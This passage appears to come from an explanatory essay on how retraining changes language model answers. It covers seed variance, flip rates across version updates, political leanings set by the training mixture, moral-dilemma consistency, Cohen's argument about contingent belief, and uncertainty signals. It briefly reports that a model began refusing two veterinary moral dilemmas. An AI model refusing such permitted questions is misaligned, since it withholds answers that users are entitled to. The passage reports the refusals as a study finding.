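Sharing the first tenth of training removes about 31% of the disagreement between versions of a model, and sharing the first half removes 63%. For nine tenths, the formula gives 82%. The early steps therefore have a disproportionately large effect.

The law is based on little data. The largest model had 170 million parameters, each size had one parent run and one independent run for comparison, and no branch shared more than 62.5% of training. The law is also wrong for versions that share all their training. These versions are identical, so their disagreement falls by 100%, but the formula gives a reduction of 86%.

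Still, the law can correct a test that saves compute by comparing two versions that share half their training. If those versions show a spread of 0.010, the law implies about 0.027 for independent runs, because only 37% of the disagreement remains in the test. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest this correction but have not validated it, and they warn that errors grow when that percentage is small.

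Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes even less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains small sets of additional ones, called adapters. The researchers froze models that had completed 62.5% of their training and trained two adapters on the remaining text. Pairs of adapted models disagreed 9% to 18% as much as independent runs, while pairs in which all the weights continued training disagreed 25% to 38% as much. The two kinds of run also used different optimiser settings, which may explain part of the gap. An ensemble of adapters would make most answers look more stable than they are.

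The researchers also tried to restore the lost disagreement by rewarding a branch for differing from its parent. Spread more than doubled, but the individual models became worse, which cancelled nearly all the benefit. Developers can thus easily produce high disagreement by training worse models, so comparing developers' levels of disagreement would mean little unless their versions were about equally good.

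### Repeating only the fine-tuning

Fine-tuning studies come closer to measuring the flip rate because they compare answers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* reports fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, on each of 13 language tasks with five random seeds. Its consistency score is the share of test items on which two versions give the same answer, averaged over all ten pairs. Subtracting that score from 100% gives the average disagreement between two versions.

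Agreement varied by task. Pairs of versions agreed on 98.1% of items when classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The task most like answering factual questions was BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage of text. Pairs agreed on 94.8% of its questions, so two versions gave conflicting answers to about one in twenty, even though both were given the passage. Average accuracy on BoolQ was 85%.

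Agreement was lowest, at 67.6%, on COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Average accuracy was 73%, so versions that made their mistakes independently would have agreed on about 61% of items. But accuracy also varied by about 13 percentage points between seeds, so some runs had probably failed to learn the task, and a developer would not release those. WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is a better example because accuracy varied by less than three points around an average of 68%, but pairs of versions still conflicted on 21% of items.

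Consistency tended to be higher with larger training sets, but the correlation was only 0.41. The published figures also need to be read with some care, because two of them appear inconsistent. On one task, average accuracy was 98.8%, so pairs of versions should agree on at least 97.6% of items on average, but the reported consistency is 91.6%.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) provides a more recent case, on detecting hallucinations about images. It compares twelve runs on 1,000 test items, where each run fine-tuned the same model with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA. All twelve runs were right on 92.0% of the items and all were wrong on 1.8%. On the remaining 6.2%, some runs were right and others were wrong. This figure counts an item even if only one run differed, so it resembles ambiguity more than the flip rate, which would be lower for most of these items. The paper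 attributes the changes to the seed alone, but the number of training examples also varied.

One of the models the authors submitted to the competition got 35 items wrong. Every run missed 18 of these, so a retraining disclosure would not have flagged them. The other 17 were among the 62 items on which the runs differed, and the submitted model answered the remaining 45 correctly. A warning on all 62 would have caught about half the model's errors, but nearly three quarters of the warnings would have been on correct answers. Anyone who read the warnings as signs of error would have been misled, even though they were accurate about retraining.

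The experiment also shows that chance differences between runs can easily look like improvement. In the runs submitted to the competition, the error rate fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew. In a repeat with three new seeds, the average error stayed at about 4% at every training set size.

### When a new release replaces an old one

Users mostly experience retraining as a new release. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) compared several open models before and after their developers updated them. For each task, they trained a LoRA adapter on each version with the same data and procedure, then counted negative flips, the items that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. On two multiple-choice tests and one set of mathematics problems, 2% to 12% of all items were negative flips.

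The table shows results for three of the updates on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies and negative flip rates.

| Update | Test | Accuracy, old → new | Right → wrong, share of all items | Wrong → right, share of all items | Share of old correct answers lost |
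|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 → 2 | HellaSwag | 72.7% → 72.9% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 14% |
| Vicuna 1.3 → 1.5 | HellaSwag | 72.2% → 71.5% | 10.5% | 9.8% | 15% |
| Phi 1.5 → 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8% → 78.0% | 3.1% | 11.4% | 4% |
| Llama 1 → 2 | GSM8K | 24.5% → 33.1% | 8.5% | 17.1% | 35% |
| Vicuna 1.3 → 1.5 | GSM8K | 26.7% → 29.9% | 11.6% | 14.8% | 43% |
| Phi 1.5 → 2 | GSM8K | 30.0% → 48.2% | 5.9% | 24.0% | 20% |

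In the first row, the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 changed accuracy on HellaSwag by less than 0.2 percentage points, but about 21% of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Echterhoff and colleagues found that changes from right to wrong were more common when an update improved accuracy less. In that respect, a minor update looks like retraining with a new seed, since much of the change replaces some answers with others that are equally accurate overall, rather than correcting errors.

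The negative flip rate is lower than the flip rate because it leaves out corrections and changes from one wrong answer to another. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that changes between wrong answers matter too, since users may have learned to work around a model's old mistakes. They propose counting every changed answer that is wrong in the new version. That count still leaves out corrections, which a retraining disclosure would have to include.

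They also showed that a developer can reduce flips by training for stability. They trained another adapter to stay closer to the old model where the adapter's own predictions were wrong. For the Llama update, this cut negative flips on HellaSwag by about 40% and raised accuracy.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined six updates of open models across about two years of releases. Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. They always took each model's most likely next token, so random sampling could not change the answers. When asked to name the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey.

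Sheng and Lu count negative flips as a share of the answers the old model got right, so the same flips produce a higher rate than under Echterhoff and colleagues' measure. On HumanEval, a programming test, the old models solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those solutions. Each update's rate therefore lies somewhere between 8% and 40%. On a second programming test, with 17 to 40 flips among 121 to 296 correct solutions, it lies between 6% and 33%. These results concern programs rather than factual answers, but they confirm that models newer than those of 2023 also lose correct answers when updated. Sheng and Lu mainly studied how to predict which answers will flip, and found that no single signal worked best throughout.

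### What follows for frontier models

Outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on the most capable commercial models. The largest public models that differ only by seed have 9.7 billion parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters and different seeds, but the researchers who trained those models had not released them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues included a pair of DeepSeek models with 671 billion parameters, but the two share their early training.

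If disagreement between retrained models kept falling with size at the measured rates, a model with a trillion parameters would still have 40% to 69% as much of it as one with 9.7 billion. Retraining would therefore still change predictions noticeably, but nobody has measured how many answers to users would also change.

When a question has one correct answer, two versions of a model can conflict only if at least one of them is wrong. Two versions that each answer 95% of a test correctly can therefore conflict on at most 10% of it. The flip rate must be low for common facts, which frontier models nearly always get right, but it could still be high for obscure names and dates. The results on rare words and difficult tokens suggest this, but they come from much smaller models.

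Developers who fine-tune with several seeds and keep the best run, as the Tulu 3 team did, could ask the rejected runs a few thousand factual questions and count the answers that conflict with the released model's. This would take modest resources. Because the runs share the same pretraining, the count would probably underestimate how many answers a full retraining would change.

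## Opinions and value judgements that depend on training

Accurate models can only rarely contradict one another on factual questions, because each contradiction means that at least one of them is wrong. But two versions of a model could disagree every time they are asked "Should the government admit fewer immigrants?" without either making a demonstrable error.

To check whether a model's stated confidence is calibrated, a developer needs an answer key, and moral questions have no agreed one. Philosophers disagree about whether these questions have correct answers at all. If they don't, the probability that a verdict is correct is undefined, and "70% sure" can at most describe how strongly the model leans. In either case, a developer can still measure how often retraining changes the model's answer.

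Many political questions are partly factual. Two versions of a model may disagree about raising the minimum wage because they value fairness and growth differently, or because they expect different effects on employment. The developer can't tell which from a high flip rate. The developer also has to decide whether a change from "yes" to "there are good arguments on both sides" counts as a flip.

### Political answers and the training mixture

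Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how far a developer can move a model's opinions by changing the examples used in post-training. They selected American survey questions on which two groups' majority answers differed, which gave 200 questions for Democrats and Republicans, 156 for two levels of education and 104 for two religious groups. They trained on reworded versions of some questions and held the rest back, to see whether the opinions would spread to topics the training did not cover.

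For each pair of groups, the researchers built eleven training sets, in which the share of answers from the first group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They used these sets to train three base models with seven or eight billion parameters each: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. Their agreement score for the party questions is

agreement = Democratic answers / (Democratic answers + Republican answers)

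A model that gives the Democratic majority's answer to 60 questions and the Republican majority's answer to 40 scores 0.6.

After fine-tuning on the eleven mixtures, Llama-3.1-8B scored from 0.00 to 0.99 on the topics covered in training, so the same base model could be trained to imitate either party almost perfectly. When they answered directly, all three models exaggerated the imbalance in their training data. Llama scored 0.72 after training on 60% Democratic answers and 0.26 after training on 40%. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the share of Democratic answers in the training data.

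On topics that training did not cover, the scores moved in the same direction but by a smaller amount. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of Llama models with opposite leanings. The average gap in agreement was 63 percentage points on covered topics and 29 points on uncovered topics.

### Separating accident from the developer's choice

In an appendix to the same study, Liu and colleagues measured the effect of chance by repeating the party experiment with three seeds. The seeds changed the order of the examples, the starting values of the added weights and the random sampling in reinforcement learning. They did this for five sequences of post-training methods. Every sequence begins with fine-tuning on example answers. Some add direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers), GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning) or both.

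The table compares the two effects for Llama-3.1-8B on covered topics. The last column shows the standard deviation between seeds, as a root mean square over the eleven mixtures.

| Training sequence | Democratic share in final stage | Agreement score | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 40% → 60% | 0.26 → 0.72 | 0.042 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | 40% → 60% | 0.24 → 0.75 | 0.023 |
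| Fine-tuning, GRPO | 40% → 60% | 0.24 → 0.70 | 0.025 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | 30% → 80% | 0.22 → 0.74 | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO | 40% → 60% | 0.25 → 0.77 | 0.056 |

Changing the data mixture moved the score by 9 to 22 times the standard deviation between seeds. That standard deviation ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 across all three models and five sequences. In this experiment, a model's overall political leaning depended heavily on the data and only slightly on the random seed.

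These seed figures probably understate how much chance affects opinions. The runs repeated only post-training, so every version of a model shared the same pretraining. The agreement score also combines many questions, and versions with equal scores may disagree on individual ones. If every answer matches one party or the other, two versions that both score 0.99 can conflict on at most 2% of the questions, since each departs from the Democratic answer on only 1%. Two versions that both score 0.50 might agree on everything or conflict on everything. The agreement score is therefore least informative about the flip rate for a balanced mixture, which a developer might choose for fairness.

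Developers can choose the mixture deliberately, for example by training only on Republican answers, but they can also set it unintentionally. A developer who collects a million helpful replies without checking their politics could end up with 40% or 60% from one side, and in this experiment that difference was enough to reverse the model's leaning. In the terms of Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi's review, such a mixture is conventional or arbitrary rather than intentional, which is a reason to include other mixtures in the set of plausible retrainings.

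Opinions can even spread through training data that contains none. Developers often train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher" model. Liu and colleagues had pairs of Llama models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions on common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics, then trained students on the answers. The students came to lean the same way as their teachers. The average gap between students of opposite teachers was only 1 to 6 percentage points, but a developer who chose a teacher for its mathematics would have had no reason to expect any gap.

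### Which stage sets the stance

To find out whether retraining would change a model's opinion, a developer has to repeat the training stage that produced it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through post-training. At regular points they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. They sampled five replies to each question, and another model, GPT-4o, classified each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 92%.

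Fine-tuning had the largest effect, and it came early. Bhatia and colleagues compared two widely used training sets, neither designed to teach opinions. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant examples are neutral. Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and responses, and 67% of its relevant examples are supportive. On immigration, training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral reply by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a supportive reply by 0.15 and hardly changed the probability of a neutral one.

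A developer might choose between these two sets based on the quality of their instructions, without checking how each set affects answers about immigration. The resulting models would not necessarily contradict each other, because the main difference is between neutral and supportive replies. Whether that difference counts as a flip depends on the rule for neutral answers.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular sets of preferred and rejected replies, and concluded that this stage rarely changes the stance set by fine-tuning. They attribute this to the pairs, whose two replies usually differ in style but take much the same position. Some of their results fit that conclusion less well. For example, SimPO, one of the three training methods they compared, raised the probability of a supportive reply on climate change by 0.27.

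Preference training could change opinions more when one reply in each pair clearly supported a position and the other opposed it. The researchers built 9,453 such pairs. Using DPO to reward support for immigration raised the small Llama model's probability of giving a supportive reply by 0.53, while SimPO raised it by only 0.15 with the same data. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that penalises departures from the fine-tuned model, left the probability unchanged.

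Liu and colleagues also found that a model's opinions after retraining can depend on its earlier training. A second round of fine-tuning on a nearly balanced mixture could bring any of their eleven Llama models back to an even split, but DPO on a balanced mixture left each model near its earlier leaning. A developer who repeated only a final DPO stage could therefore find the opinions very stable, even though a different mixture in the previous stage would have reversed them.

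A user who fails to argue an assistant out of a view has learned little about what retraining would do. Liu and colleagues told some of their models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. Models that leaned Republican after both the first and second stages switched only 2% of the answers that matched their side, while those that stayed near the middle switched 58%. The opinions of the firmest models still depended on the training mixture as much as those of the other models.

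### Moral dilemmas and an unchanged model name

Answers to contested questions are also hard to measure because, even without retraining, a model's answers vary with how the question is asked. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024) describes a test of 8,000 questions on 300 topics, which researchers reworded, extended with follow-ups and translated. The models of the time gave less consistent answers on topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. This sensitivity to wording could make retrained versions seem to disagree more than they do.

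*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows how strongly the format of a question can affect a model's answers about morality. The study tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on twenty moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking tended to answer no both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked separately whether it opposed the same action. The effect measured 0.91 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Most of it came from the word "no" and the rest from the order of the options. If two retrained versions of a model differed only in their bias toward the word "no", a yes-or-no test would show a moral disagreement that did not exist.

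Letting the models answer in their own words largely solved this problem. Huang had two other models classify the decisions, and they agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored. In 97.5% of replies, both found that the model clearly committed to one course of action. Current models therefore usually take a side on such dilemmas when a user asks what they would do, so researchers could compare the verdicts of retrained versions.

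Huang scored each model's stance on moral dilemmas from −1, for following a moral rule, to +1, for accepting harm to achieve a greater good. The models mostly ranked the dilemmas similarly, but on one dilemma Gemini 3 Flash scored +0.99 while all the other models scored below zero, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from the same developer, at −0.73. This gap shows that models from the same developer can disagree on a moral question. It does not measure how much retraining changes a model's answers, because the two Gemini models are different products rather than retrained versions of one model.

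Huang also found that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Between June and August 2026, Huang repeated matched questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6. With thinking switched off, the size of the option-order effect fell by about half, from 0.176 to 0.091, although this estimate is based on only 11 matched groups of questions. The effect of asking about approval rather than opposition stayed at 0.273. In the same period, the model began to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary medicine.

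Retraining probably did not cause this, because Anthropic's documentation says that the weights behind a model name do not change, though the surrounding software that routes requests, screens them for safety and samples the answers may. Huang could not identify the cause. The results also do not show that the model's moral stance changed, since they measured only changes in how sensitive it was to option order and how willing it was to answer. A developer who counted the refusals as flips would be measuring changes in the service, not differences between training runs.

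A model's answers can vary without any change to the service. When Huang repeated identical prompts 3 to 14 days apart, GPT-5.6 Luna gave a different answer about one time in seven, although its average stance stayed almost exactly the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed only about 1% of its answers when asked again two weeks later. Any count of answers that change between retrained versions would have to allow for this background rate.

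### Should "I would have believed otherwise" lower confidence?

People's opinions also depend on accidents of their past, and philosophers have long argued about what this implies. In the lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, G. A. Cohen imagines identical twins separated at birth, one now a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. They know each other's arguments and have replies to them. Then each realises that she would almost certainly hold the other's faith if they had swapped homes. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for both to keep their convictions.

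Cohen, who grew up in a communist home, admits that discovering a twin who was raised in a moderate home and easily tolerates some inequality would shake Cohen's firm egalitarianism. The same worry arises outside religion and politics. In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, mainly because Europe seemed more exciting. Philosophers at Oxford relied on a distinction between analytic truths, which hold by the meanings of their words alone ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on more than that. At Harvard, Willard Van Orman Quine argued that no such division exists. Cohen studied Quine's arguments closely and rejected them, but later noticed that people of the same generation who had studied at Harvard mostly accepted them, which could hardly be a coincidence. Cohen had to admit that going to Oxford was, in some sense, the reason for believing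 in the distinction, even though going there is no evidence that the distinction is sound.

Cohen turns the worry into an argument with three premises:

1. It is irrational to believe one claim rather than a rival claim when you know that you lack good reason to prefer it.
2. You lack good reason to prefer it when you cannot justifiably believe that your grounds are better than another person's grounds for the rival.
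3. Many people can see that they hold a belief because of their upbringing, and not because they have better grounds than those who hold the rival belief.

It follows that these beliefs are irrational, though Cohen does not fully endorse that conclusion. The premises look hard to deny, yet most people do not regard such beliefs as irrational.

The most important reply is that a belief can depend on an accident and still have excellent support. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) begins with an example in which White believes that a friend's new baby is a boy because White remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. Pointing out what caused a belief is therefore not a criticism unless the cause is also shown not to be a good reason for it.

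Cohen accepts much of this. People who would have believed in a flat earth if their parents had taught it need not doubt that the earth is round, because they can point to overwhelming evidence. The Argument applies only when believers cannot find any difference in quality between their grounds and those for the rival view. It can apply even if they have reflected carefully and have real reasons for their view. So the reply protects well-supported beliefs from premise 3, but not the twins' beliefs or Cohen's own view of the analytic-synthetic distinction.

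Cohen rejects the answer that Oxford students heard a deeper case for the distinction than outsiders did, because Harvard students presumably heard an equally deep case against it.

Another reply disputes premise 2. Cohen credits Brian Barry with an example in which two people see the same play and agree on its strengths and weaknesses, but disagree about how good it is because they weigh them differently. Both have reasons, and neither seems irrational. Cohen responds that each may keep their view if they believe their own judgement is better, but that keeping it begins to look odd if they attribute the difference to background alone. This response is weaker than the one about depth because it assumes that equally strong grounds can never leave room for two reasonable verdicts. Barry's example calls that assumption into question, and such room seems most likely on questions of value.

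The dispute remains open. Vavova (2016) observes in *Irrelevant Influences* that influences of this kind are so common that some philosophers doubt whether many of our beliefs are justified, while others doubt that there is anything to worry about. Boot, in an essay also titled *Paradoxes of Conviction*, considers Cohen's Argument fallacious. Silva (2018) argues in *Etiological information and diminishing justification* that learning where a belief came from can, by itself, reduce its justification. Silva's example is a theist who becomes slightly less confident in her faith when she learns that it is due to her upbringing.

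Egeland (2022), in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, argues that arguments that challenge a belief by citing its origin generally have a simple and valid form, so whether they succeed depends on the particular causal explanation. "You believe it because of your upbringing" is too vague to settle anything, because it doesn't explain how the upbringing led to the belief.

### Applying the argument to a model

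Cohen's Argument is about human believers, so applying it to language models is an extrapolation. Egeland's point applies to them directly, because "retraining would change this opinion" is just as vague until somebody says how the retraining would differ.

Random seeds give the cleanest parallel with the twins. Suppose half the versions of a model say that eating meat is wrong and half say it isn't, and only their seeds differ. They all learned from the same text by the same method, so nobody can claim that one had better evidence. Premise 3, which is often debatable for people, is then close to certain. But Liu and colleagues measured only a small effect of seeds on overall leaning, and no study in this area seems to have counted how often seeds reverse individual verdicts.

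Changing the data mixture has a larger measured effect on a model's answers but gives less reason to doubt them. If a model would endorse a flat earth after training on flat-earth websites, that is no reason to distrust its present answer, since the alternative training was worse. A developer may likewise be able to defend one set of moral examples as better reasoned than another, but cannot say this of a political mixture that nobody examined. A model that leans one way because 60% of its examples happened to do so is in much the same position as Cohen, who went to Oxford to see Europe.

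If retrained versions of a model answer a factual question and split evenly between two incompatible dates, at most half of them are right. A user who knows nothing else should give the date they received no more than a 50% chance of being correct. The same reasoning holds for moral questions if they have correct answers. If they don't, an even split shows only that this kind of training does not favour the verdict over its opposite, not that the verdict is probably wrong. That still matters to a user who thought the verdict came from careful judgement.

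How much it matters that retraining would change an answer also depends on whether the user relies on the model's arguments or only on its verdict. The user can examine an argument against eating meat directly, and its quality doesn't depend on which training seed produced it. A user given only a verdict has no argument to examine and must rely entirely on the model. Even when the model gives arguments, the user has usually seen only one side's case, and a version of the model with the opposite view might have presented the other side just as well. Cohen's example of the two graduate schools raises the same problem.

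In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi describes "gray cases", in which learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief is cause for concern but does not justify giving the belief up. Yarandi argues that a person in such a case has a reason to address the concern. For a user who learns that another training run might have produced an assistant that defended the opposite view, the obvious response is to ask the assistant for the best case for that view. Whether developers have a duty to prompt users to do this is a separate question. A warning that retraining might change an answer would be useful only if it appeared on the verdicts that retraining would change, and a deployed assistant would have to identify those without access to its other versions.

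## What one model's internal signals reveal about its retrained versions

A developer with only one version of a model can't count how many retrained versions would disagree with it, but can examine its answer probabilities, its internal activations and its response to small changes in the input. Any of these might be related to how much retraining would change the model's answers. The answer probabilities alone can't show this, because if a model gives "yes" a probability of 70%, its retrained versions may all give 70% or may differ widely.

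To distinguish these cases, a model would have to represent how sure it is of the 70% probability. Researchers call this second-order uncertainty.

### Why ordinary training doesn't teach it

Training on outcomes can teach a model good probabilities. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, predicting 70% gives the lowest average loss. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) asked whether a loss could also teach a model how sure to be of that 70%. Their model outputs a range of possible probabilities with a weight on each. The wider this range, the less sure the model is.

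They assumed that the model learns from independent tosses of one coin, and that the loss compares the model's range with one observed toss at a time. For a loss to be suitable, they required that the reported uncertainty shrink on average as the number of tosses grows, and that the model settle on the true probability with unlimited tosses.

Several published methods score the range by averaging the losses of the probabilities in it. The usual losses are convex, which means that

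loss of the average probability ≤ average loss of the probabilities

A model can therefore always minimize its loss by putting all its weight on one probability. After three tosses with two heads, it does so by being completely certain that the coin lands heads exactly two thirds of the time, and it would be no more certain after three million tosses.

Some methods add a penalty for narrow ranges, and the developer sets its strength. Bengs and colleagues prove that too weak a penalty leaves the false certainty in place and too strong a penalty stops the model from ever settling on the truth. They do not prove whether some strengths in between avoid both problems. In their simulations with a fair coin, they measured reported uncertainty on a scale from 0 to about 10. With a penalty strength of 0.1, it fell from 7.4 after 10 tosses to 1.6 after 100,000. With a strength of 10, it fell only from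 almost 10 to 4.9. A heavily biased coin gave similar numbers, so reported uncertainty depended much more on the penalty strength than on the coin.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) generalised the result in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. They conclude that there seems to be no loss that rewards faithful second-order uncertainty the way ordinary losses reward accurate probabilities.

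The problem is that the data record how the coin landed but not how uncertain the model should have been. By contrast, a developer can measure retraining instability as a flip rate, once they have chosen the set of plausible retrainings. The theorems give no reason to expect a model to learn its own instability from ordinary text, but they don't rule out training it on measured flip rates.

### Training on pairs of answers

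A model can learn more about what it doesn't know if the training data contain two independent answers to each question. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) compares the model to a student who may look at a neighbour's answer. A student who already knows the subject gains nothing by looking, so how much the model changes its prediction after seeing one answer shows how much it didn't know.

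Suppose a model gives a coin a 50% chance of heads because it knows that the coin is fair. Seeing one toss land heads should not change its prediction for the next. Now suppose the coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that does so 10% of the time, and the model can't tell which. Its first prediction is again 50%, but after seeing heads it should predict heads with 82%. Johnson and colleagues turn this change into a variance:

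variance = p(answer) × [p(same answer again, after seeing it once) − p(answer)]

For the fair coin, the variance is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the unknown coin, it is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. This equals the variance of the true probability, which is 0.4 above or below the model's 50%.

The proof assumes that both answers are independent draws from the true distribution for the same question, and that the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated. Under these assumptions, the model's estimates are right on average across questions it can't tell apart, though not necessarily for each one. Johnson and colleagues expect large models trained on enough paired data to come close to this calibration. For yes-or-no questions, they can also construct valid confidence intervals for a poorly calibrated model if they have a separate set of paired answers. Their method outperformed existing techniques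 on ambiguous images, synthetic language tasks and a simulated navigation task.

Ordinary web text rarely contains two independent answers to the same question, and pages that copy one another don't count as independent. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) also relies on extra labels, using examples that several people have annotated to predict a set of probability distributions. The set contains the true distribution with a chosen frequency, such as 90% of the time.

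Even with suitable data, the variance measures how far the model is from the truth, not how far it is from its retrained versions. If every version is too small to distinguish the two biased coins, each will output 50%, and seeing a toss would improve each version's prediction, even though retraining would not change the answer.

*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) helps to show what a retraining disclosure could add. Hoarau calls an ensemble epistemically calibrated if its average prediction matches how often the event happens, whatever the spread of the members' predictions. He proves that the spread in such an ensemble carries no information about the outcome beyond the average. If the average is 70%, a "yes" answer is right 70% of the time, whether all members predict 70% or seven in ten predict nearly 100% and the rest nearly 0%.

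But a user of an AI assistant doesn't see that average. In the divided case, the user probably hears from a version that is nearly sure the answer is yes. Learning how the other versions divide should lower the user's confidence from nearly 100% to about 70%.

### Predicting changes from confidence

The signal that takes the least computation is the probability the model gives its own answer. Sheng and Lu tested how well this confidence predicts negative flips, cases where an old version answers correctly and its successor doesn't. Their main analysis covers six tests and five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They measure confidence as the probability of the chosen option for multiple-choice questions, and as the average log-probability of the response's tokens for mathematics and code.

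The table gives the range of AUROC across the five updates, counting only questions that the old model answered correctly.

| Test | Low confidence in the old model | Low confidence in the new model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | 0.74–0.84 | 0.82–0.85 |
| GPQA, multiple-choice science | 0.65–0.75 | 0.66–0.75 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.54–0.68 | 0.62–0.78 |
| MATH, harder mathematics | 0.55–0.70 | 0.57–0.68 |
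| HumanEval, programming | 0.44–0.64 | 0.61–0.81 |
| MBPP, programming | 0.48–0.70 | 0.62–0.81 |

Before an update, a developer has only the old model's signals. That model's confidence predicts flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro but is unreliable on programs. The HumanEval figures are also imprecise, since the lowest comes from 10 flips among 43 correct solutions. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that confidence works better for multiple choice because the answer is a single choice, whereas one mistake anywhere can break an otherwise fluent program.

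Two other signals from the old model were also tried on the multiple-choice tests. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between the scores of the top two options did about as well as confidence. The spread of the model's attention over the prompt did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.65.

Signals that require the new model can score far higher. One measure of how far the two models' answer probabilities differ reached 0.94 to 1.00 on MMLU-Pro. But this is close to measuring the change itself, which a developer with both models can do by comparing their answers. These signals can help a developer decide when to fall back on the old model after an update, but they can't be used to warn users before a new version exists.

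A deployed model also can't restrict its warnings to its correct answers. When Sheng and Lu included the old model's wrong answers, the AUROC of its confidence on MMLU-Pro dropped to between 0.53 and 0.59. Much of that drop probably occurs because low-confidence answers are often wrong, and a wrong answer by definition can't become a negative flip, even if retraining changes it.

A disclosure about retraining covers any conflicting answer the retrained model would give, including a correction. In the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, 365 of 3,000 MMLU-Pro answers went from right to wrong (negative flips). Given the published change in accuracy, about 430 went from wrong to right, and others must have changed from one wrong option to another. Negative flips were therefore less than half of all changes. Low confidence may predict change in general better than the 0.53 to 0.59 for negative flips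 suggests, but Sheng and Lu did not test this.

Most of these updates also improved the model, so they are not random retrainings. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 comes closest to a random retraining on MMLU-Pro, where accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points, although Llama 3.1 missed 277 of the 951 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly. Llama 3's confidence predicted those losses with an AUROC of 0.84, the best result in its column.

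### Testing the neighbourhood of an input

A model can be confident about one input but much less confident about almost identical ones. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* treats this as a warning sign that retraining may change the confident prediction. The paper describes fine-tuning a language model several times on simple two-dimensional data, changing only the seed. Small patches of odd predictions appeared in regions where the model should have been sure. These patches moved unpredictably from one seed to the next, so a confident prediction in or near one may change when the model is retrained.

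Their measure, local stability, needs only one fine-tuned model:

1. Turn a row of a table into text, such as "The age is 42", and convert the text into the list of numbers, called an embedding, that the model processes.
2. Record the probability f(x) that the model gives its predicted class.
3. Make 30 slightly altered copies of the embedding by adding small random numbers, and record the probability of the same class for each copy.
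4. Take the average of those 30 probabilities and subtract their average distance from the original probability.

As a formula, with k copies xᵢ:

local stability = (1/k) Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/k) Σ |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|

If the model gives its prediction 90% and every altered copy also gives it 90%, local stability is 0.9. If half the copies give it 90% and half give it 30%, the average is 0.6 and the average distance is 0.3, so local stability is only 0.3, even though the model's stated confidence is still 90%.

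The researchers tested the measure on six public datasets, including records about income, credit, diabetes and heart disease. For each setting, they fine-tuned 40 models with different seeds and counted how often pairs of models gave conflicting predictions. They compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, whose absolute value is 1 when two rankings are identical or exactly reversed. The table shows this absolute value for models fine-tuned on 128 examples.

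| Dataset | Confidence and disagreement | Local stability and disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| German Credit | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Diabetes | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Bank | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Heart | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Car | 0.26 | 0.91 |

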